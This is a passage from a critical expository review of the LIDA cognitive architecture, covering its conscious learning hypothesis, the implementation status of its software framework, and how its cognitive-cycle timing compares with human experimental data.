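Because LIDA's memories learn from the broadcast, the model implies that significant learning in people depends on consciousness, a claim its developers call the conscious learning hypothesis. Franklin and colleagues hold that consciousness is necessary and sufficient for significant learning in unimpaired humans. Kugele also holds that it is necessary, but allows that some broadcasts produce no significant learning.

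As evidence of sufficiency, the developers cite a 1973 experiment in which Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, and they later recognised the great majority. This is impressive evidence that attended material leaves a trace, but weaker evidence that a single broadcast does, because at five to ten cycles a second each picture could have received 25 to 50 broadcasts. Forgetting doesn't count against the hypothesis, since the developers can always explain a forgotten item as one that LIDA learned and then lost. A fair test would need to detect the trace before it decayed.

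The claim that consciousness is necessary for learning is bolder. Franklin and colleagues attribute apparent subliminal learning to priming, in which an unseen stimulus briefly influences a later response. They consider its effects too narrow and short-lived to be significant. They also note that people are conscious during experiments on implicit learning, in which they pick up a pattern without being able to describe it.

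That reply is incomplete, because a person can be conscious of the examples without being conscious of the pattern. In LIDA, a codelet might detect the pattern, but PAM could store it only after it was broadcast, and the person should then often be able to report it. A better explanation within the model is that the person stores only the examples. Sparse distributed memory would combine their common features, and the pattern could influence later behaviour without ever having been broadcast.

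Experiments on vision pose a more direct challenge. In 2001, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues repeatedly showed people background motion too weak for them to see its direction while they worked on another task. In later tests with visible motion, the participants had improved for that particular direction. In 2009, Aaron Seitz, Dongho Kim and Watanabe found similar improvement in thirsty participants for visual patterns that the researchers had hidden from awareness and paired with drops of water. These effects built up through training, so brief priming explains them poorly.

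The evidence on learning to choose actions is more favourable to LIDA. A 2008 study led by Mathias Pessiglione reported that people could learn from subliminal cues which choices would win or lose money. But in experiments that Lina Skora and colleagues published in 2021, people learned this kind of task only when they were aware of the cues.

These results make the hypothesis plausible for events, facts and choices, but too strong for the fine tuning of perception. A defender could call such tuning insignificant, but without an independent standard of significance, almost no evidence could then count against the hypothesis. LIDA could instead allow small changes to PAM without a broadcast. The hypothesis would no longer be universal, but the rest of the architecture would stay the same.

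### What exists in software

The LIDA Framework is the Java software for building LIDA agents. A developer lists an agent's modules and their settings in a configuration file, and can add schemes there by hand. The Framework supplies default versions of most modules and runs their tasks in parallel. Developers must still write the parts that connect an agent to its environment, including much of sensory memory and sensory-motor memory.

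In 2014, learning was still mostly conceptual. The developers had working code for episodic learning, and for a form of procedural learning that predated the Framework, but had tested neither by reproducing human data. Franklin and colleagues' 2016 tutorial rates twenty modules and mechanisms:

| Status in the Framework, 2016 | Modules and mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Workspace, conscious contents queue, global workspace, transient episodic memory, declarative memory, procedural memory, action selection |
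| Partly implemented | Sensory memory, PAM, structure-building codelets, attention codelets, sensory-motor memory, motor plan execution, learning |
| Not implemented | Spatial memory, robot interface, emotions, alarms, volitional decision making, moral decision making |

Individual agents had partial versions of spatial memory, the robot interface and moral decision making. Neither the Framework nor any agent implemented emotions, alarms or volitional decisions. The rating for attentional learning is harder to interpret because one passage of the tutorial describes the creation of new attention codelets as undeveloped, while another reports an agent that created them during an experiment.

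Even a component described as "fully implemented" may be greatly simplified. According to Kugele, the Framework activates schemes by comparing nodes and ignores the links between them. An agent built this way could respond identically to a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog, because the nodes are the same and only the links show who did what.

The Cognitive Computing Research Group's list of papers includes later work on several of the gaps. Daqi Dong and Franklin published a model of sensorimotor learning in 2015, and Nisrine Ait Khayi and Franklin published one in 2018 on learning the meaning of vervet monkeys' alarm calls. Kugele and Franklin published "Learning in LIDA" in 2021.

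*"Conscious" Multi-Modal Perceptual Learning for Grounded Simulation-Based Cognition* (Kugele and Franklin, 2020) combines LIDA with variational autoencoders for perceptual learning. These neural networks compress an image or other input into a short description and learn to reconstruct the input from it. Similar inputs usually get similar descriptions. In Kugele's later version, PAM nodes store these descriptions and become active in proportion to how similar the descriptions are to what the agent is sensing. Reconstructing an input from a description gives the agent a form of mental imagery.

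Kugele tested imagery with an agent that compared shapes made of joined squares. PAM could not recognise a shape that had been turned by only ten degrees, so the agent had to rotate the shape in imagination first. The task demonstrates imagery well, but the agent needed imagery partly because its perception was limited. In his dissertation, Kugele also gave LIDA its first working method for creating new schemes. The method records what tends to accompany an action's success and adds it to the scheme's context.

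In 2014, LIDA's developers listed its main weaknesses. It had no working deliberation or other thinking that takes many cycles, which they considered the major strength of older architectures such as Soar and ACT-R. It also had no model of language, no metacognition and very little on causality or probability, and they had implemented and verified only a small part of the design. The alarm-call work was meant as a step toward language, and Kugele's imagery agent performs tasks that take several cycles, but neither amounts to general deliberation or conversation.

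Profligate learning is the most important part of LIDA still to be demonstrated. In 2016, Franklin and colleagues were still planning a simulated robot that would go through the developmental period they had proposed in 2007. Running such an agent long enough for it to forget most of what it had stored would show whether the useful entries survive decay. In 2023, Kugele still described LIDA's implementation as "far from complete".

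## How long a cycle lasts and what the experiments show

LIDA's developers have compared the timing of the cycle with human data more directly than most other parts of the model. In *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011) estimated from published brain studies that one human cycle takes 260 to 390 milliseconds in simple tasks. They then used this estimate to set the timing of two LIDA agents.

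### Adding up the phases

In the 2011 model, perception is a separate phase, and the "understanding" phase includes the competition for attention. In 2014 the developers moved perception into the understanding phase and made attending a separate phase.

| Stage in the 2011 model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Perception | 80–100 ms from the stimulus |
| Start of the broadcast | 200–280 ms from the stimulus |
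| Action selection | 60–110 ms from the start of the broadcast |
| Whole cycle | 260–390 ms |

The time to the broadcast already includes perception, so the total is the sum of the second and third rows, which ranges from 200 + 60 = 260 ms to 280 + 110 = 390 ms. Understanding and attending take place in the 100 to 200 ms between the end of perception and the broadcast.

The perception estimate rests partly on recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients. Liu and colleagues could identify the category of a pictured object from activity at the back of the brain as early as 100 ms after the picture appeared. Magnetic pulses that disrupt the visual cortex give a similar figure, because they impair sight most at 80 to 100 ms and have little effect afterwards.

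Researchers estimate when the broadcast happens by comparing brain activity when people do and do not notice the same stimulus. Gaillard and colleagues briefly flashed words, masked some of them with a second image, and placed conscious processing at 200 to 300 ms. Another study, in which people looked for a faint grating, found activity related to awareness from 240 ms. Madl and colleagues used only the earliest time from each study because later activity might belong to action selection. Their range of 200 to 280 ms is therefore an estimate of when a broadcast starts, not how long it lasts.

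The figures for action selection come mostly from subtraction. In a task where people judged whether a noisy image contained a face, Philiastides and colleagues found activity linked to attention at 220 ms and activity linked to the decision at 300 ms, a difference of 80 ms. In a reaction-time study by Bauer and colleagues, people took 279 ms on average to respond. Subtracting 200 ms for the start of conscious processing and 20 ms for the signal to reach the hand leaves about 60 ms for action selection.

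Subtraction gives the length of a stage only if that stage begins after the previous one has finished. LIDA's modules run in parallel, and Madl and colleagues note that the brain prepares several actions while it is still gathering evidence. The estimate for action selection is therefore the least certain of the three. All three estimates are probably too short for everyday tasks, because most of the experiments required no recall from memory.

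### Ten cycles a second?

If each cycle had to finish before the next began, people would complete only about three or four a second. LIDA's cycles overlap, so the rate can be higher, but the developers have given different figures for it.

The 2011 paper derives the rate of conscious moments from brain rhythms. Neurons that represent the same object tend to fire in synchrony, in the fast gamma range of 30 to 150 Hz (cycles per second). Slower theta waves, at 4 to 7 Hz, seem to control when these groups of neurons form and dissolve. In theta-gamma coupling, gamma bursts occur at a particular point in each theta wave. Madl and colleagues propose that this coupling makes the conscious broadcast possible and that each theta wave can carry only one conscious content. At 4 to 7 waves a second, each conscious moment would take roughly 140 to 250 ms.

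Some of their evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and awareness switches between the two. Doesburg and colleagues found that gamma networks formed and dissolved at the theta rate, in time with these switches. This doesn't show that the theta rhythm causes the switches.

In 2014 the developers said that overlapping cycles could occur five to ten times a second. By 2016 Franklin and colleagues were giving a rate of about 10 Hz, both for sampling the environment and for broadcasts, and citing the 2011 paper for it. They also gave the length of a cycle as 200 to 500 ms. These figures are compatible, because the number of cycles in progress equals the rate multiplied by the length:

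| Broadcasts per second | Time between broadcasts | Cycles in progress if each lasts 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 ms | 1.2 |
| 7 | 143 ms | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 ms | 3 |

The idea of three cycles running at once is coherent, but the 2011 argument allows at most seven broadcasts a second. Ten would also leave little time for the short gaps without conscious content that the model assumes between broadcasts, since Franklin and colleagues estimate that each broadcast lasts about 100 ms.

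The tutorial uses "theta-gamma coupling" for almost any pairing of a slow wave with a fast one, which partly avoids the conflict. It suggests that a cycle could last as long as a theta wave, a slower delta wave or "even alpha". Alpha waves occur about ten times a second, but each lasts only about 100 ms, half the length of the tutorial's shortest cycle. The developers' evidence therefore supports four to seven broadcasts a second better than ten.

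### Pressing a button

The first of the two agents in the 2011 paper had to press a button when a red light turned green. Madl and colleagues gave it these settings:

| Process | Interval |
|---|---|
| Sensory memory samples the light | 20 ms |
| Feature detectors run | 30 ms |
| Attention codelets run | 200 ms |
| Default trigger forces a broadcast | 200 ms after the last one |
| Procedural memory retrieves schemes and an action is chosen | 110 ms |

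With these settings, the agent samples the light 50 times a second but broadcasts about five times a second, so neither process runs at 10 Hz.

Over 30 trials the agent took 283 ms on average, compared with about 200 ms for people. Madl and colleagues attribute most of the gap to anticipation, because people prepare the movement before the light changes and LIDA could not. This explanation is plausible, but it means that human reaction time in this task is not a clean measure of a full cycle.

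The agent's cycle time is weak evidence for the model. Madl and colleagues set the attention codelets to 200 ms, their estimate of when conscious processing starts, and action selection to 110 ms, the top of their estimated range. These settings already made it likely that the agent would finish a cycle in 260 to 390 ms.

Older architectures, which have no conscious broadcast, also come closer to the human time, which is about 190 to 220 ms for young adults, including the movement. EPIC's total is 200 ms, with 150 ms for perception and cognition and 50 ms for movement, and ACT-R's total is 235 ms.

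### Twelve lines and the length of a moment

The second agent repeated a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport. Twelve people watched a horizontal line step upward through 12 positions on a screen. In the half-screen version, the screen then went blank for as long as the line had taken to climb. In the full-screen version, the line returned to the bottom at once. At low speeds viewers saw a single line jumping, and at higher speeds they saw several lines moving together. Above a certain speed they saw 12 stationary lines flickering. They looked for the speed at which movement disappeared, first by speeding the display up and then by slowing it down.

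Allport was testing John Stroud's theory that consciousness consists of separate moments that never overlap, and that people lose all sense of order within each one. Suppose a moment lasts 100 ms. If the half-screen display repeats every 200 ms, and the moments line up with it, one moment contains all 12 lines and the next contains none. The viewer sees flicker but no movement. If the display repeats every 100 ms, every moment contains all 12 lines, and again nothing moves. A person speeding up the display should stop at 200 ms, and a person slowing it down should stop at 100 ms. (Madl and colleagues match the two cases to the opposite speeds, but they also expect one threshold to be double the other.)

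The human thresholds were much closer together than that:

| Version | People, speeding up | People, slowing down | LIDA agent, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half screen | 95.5 ms | 81.4 ms | 96 ms |
| Full screen | 86.2 ms | 70.7 ms | 84 ms |

Allport's results fit a different theory, in which the conscious moment is a window that slides continuously along the incoming stream. LIDA keeps Stroud's discrete moments but lets them share content. Madl and colleagues compare this to an old phosphor screen, on which traces of one image last into the next. A moment that coincided with the blank screen could still contain recent lines, so perception in LIDA need not alternate between all the lines and none, as it would in Stroud's theory.

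The agent reproduced the most important result, that neither threshold is double the other. It came within about 2 ms of the thresholds people reached by speeding up, but missed those they reached by slowing down by 13 to 15 ms. Madl and colleagues consider the difference between the two directions in the human results not significant.

They don't explain how an agent with a 200 ms broadcast timer produces thresholds below 100 ms. Their paper lists settings only for the button-pressing agent, but Madl's master's thesis, *Tuning and Verifying a Psychologically Plausible Cognitive Architecture* (2011), reports that all its agents share one set of parameters. If the moving-line agent also broadcasts every 200 ms, a display that repeats every 96 ms runs twice between broadcasts. Whether the agent detects movement would then depend mainly on how long each line stays in its workspace, so the threshold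 would measure how fast percepts fade and be weak evidence of how long a cycle lasts.

The experiment also cannot show that consciousness is discrete, because LIDA and the sliding window model make the same prediction for this display once moments can share content. The agent provides a smaller but useful result, which is that a discrete model can be consistent with Allport's evidence.

### Cues and missed pictures

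A third agent looked at a screen with a white square on each side of a central cross. One square changed colour for 200 ms as a cue, then turned white again for 20 ms before a small black target appeared in one of the squares. Both people and the agent responded in about 360 ms when the target was on the cued side and 380 ms when it was on the other side. The developers explain that the cue has already activated the right scheme in procedural memory, while a target on the other side has to activate a new one, which takes 20 ms more. The match is close, but in 2011 the developers had no separate estimate for the steps within action selection, and without one the 20 ms cannot count as a prediction.

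The fourth agent simulated the attentional blink. When pictures appear in rapid succession, people often miss the second of two targets if it follows the first by about 200 to 500 ms. Madl based the test on an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which 24 people each completed 72 trials. In each trial they saw eight photographs and had to name the two that belonged to a given category, such as birds or dinner food. The second target appeared 107, 213 or 427 ms after the first. The agent had the easier visual task of picking out cars and aeroplanes among faces.

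In Madl's model, two targets 107 ms apart can enter the same coalition, so the agent reports both but may lose their order. At 213 ms the attention codelets are still in their refractory period, so the picture after the second target can be broadcast before it. By 427 ms the codelets have recovered. In the thesis, Madl graphs the agent's accuracy beside the human results and concludes that they match.

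This is the most informative of the four simulations, because the agent has to reproduce a pattern of successes and failures as well as a reaction time. But the comparison has only three data points. Madl also modelled the refractory period on the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that helps regulate attention, and Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had already used the same idea in 2005 to explain the blink. The simulation therefore shows that this explanation works inside LIDA, but not that LIDA predicts the blink.

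### What would count as a prediction

Madl and colleagues acknowledge that the matches do not prove the cognitive cycle or their timings. They describe the settings as a first step toward the constant set of parameters that Franklin wanted. Madl also wrote that a claim to model the human brain would need a much wider range of experiments.

A stronger test would fix every setting in advance and then run the agent on an experiment that was not used to choose them. The theta hypothesis suggests such a test. If each theta wave carries one broadcast, people with faster theta waves should have more frequent broadcasts and might recover sooner from the attentional blink. LIDA's developers could set an agent's timer to each person's theta rhythm, predict that person's errors, and then run the experiment. There is no obvious reason why a model without a link between theta waves and awareness would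 make the same prediction.

In *A Monitoring System for Measuring the Cognitive Cycle*, Ukov, Tsochev and Yoshinov (2025) tried to measure the cycle in people. Fourteen people took part at home, without brain recordings. Eight did a new task in which a red button turned green after an unpredictable delay, eleven did an ordinary online reaction test, and five of these people did both. Ukov and colleagues defined a cycle as the time from the colour change until the participant released the mouse button, minus 20 ms for the signal to reach the hand.

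Of the average cycle times from the new task, 25% fell between 260 and 390 ms. In the ordinary test, only one of the eleven participants had average reaction times in that range. Ukov and colleagues take this as a sign that their task measures the cycle better. This conclusion depends on the range being correct, so the study cannot also confirm the range. Another problem is that their measure includes both pressing and releasing the button, whereas LIDA's cycle ends before the movement. The time to the press alone, which involves no new theory, fitted the range better.

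Some reactions were also too fast for the model. One participant averaged 188 ms in a session of the new task, and a single response of 50 ms was almost certainly a guess. Ukov and colleagues suggest that the accepted range may need to be wider. Another option within LIDA is to class very fast responses as automatized actions that don't wait for a broadcast, but then reaction times would not measure the length of a conscious cycle.

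The study also reports that the time between press and release often repeated exactly, with values such as 17, 33, 49, 66 and 116 ms. The program updated its screen every 16.7 ms, and all these values are close to multiples of that interval. The repetition probably reflects the computer's timing rather than a rhythm in the participants.

### Newer evidence on awareness

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of two theories of consciousness, and supporters of both theories had helped design it. One was global neuronal workspace theory, a version of Baars's theory that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tied to particular brain areas. The other was integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people while they viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols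 for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

The workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found the first burst but generally not the second. Prefrontal activity revealed an image's category but not which way it was facing, although viewers could see both. The results also challenged integrated information theory, because areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronized for as long as the theory required.

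These results count against Dehaene's version more than against LIDA, whose developers allow a broadcast to start in many parts of the brain. This flexibility makes LIDA harder to refute with brain recordings, but its timing is easier to test. If broadcasts occur four to seven times a second, a person looking at an image for 1.5 seconds should have about six to ten of them. The Cogitate experiment was not designed to look for such a series.

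Researchers also disagree about when awareness begins. One possible marker is the visual awareness negativity, a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen stimuli that appears at about 200 ms. Madl and colleagues cited it to support their range, but it arises mainly toward the back of the brain, so it might reflect visual processing before any global broadcast. A later signal, the P3b, starts at around 300 ms and involves wider areas, but in 2020 Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when people did not have to report what they saw. In a 2021 study of hearing, Claire Sergent and colleagues found a different late signal, starting at about 250 ms, that did not depend on reporting. A broadcast starting at 200 to 280 ms remains plausible, but the evidence no longer supports a single agreed marker.

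The idea of discrete moments is equally unsettled. In a 2016 review, Rufin VanRullen described rhythms in perception at about 10 Hz and in attention at about 7 Hz. These rhythms would suit a version of LIDA that samples the senses ten times a second but broadcasts less often. Michael Herzog and colleagues argue for much longer moments, in which the brain processes a stimulus unconsciously for up to about 400 ms before a conscious percept appears. If these periods do not overlap, people would have only two or three percepts a second. Others, including Tomer Fekete and colleagues in 2018, dispute that perception is discrete at all.

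In 2025 Mats van Es, Mark Woolrich and colleagues at Oxford reported that large brain networks tend to become active in a recurring order, with each cycle taking 300 to 1,000 ms. That range overlaps with LIDA's estimate of 260 to 390 ms, but they did not test LIDA, and the overlap doesn't show that the cycles they found consist of perceiving, broadcasting and choosing an action.
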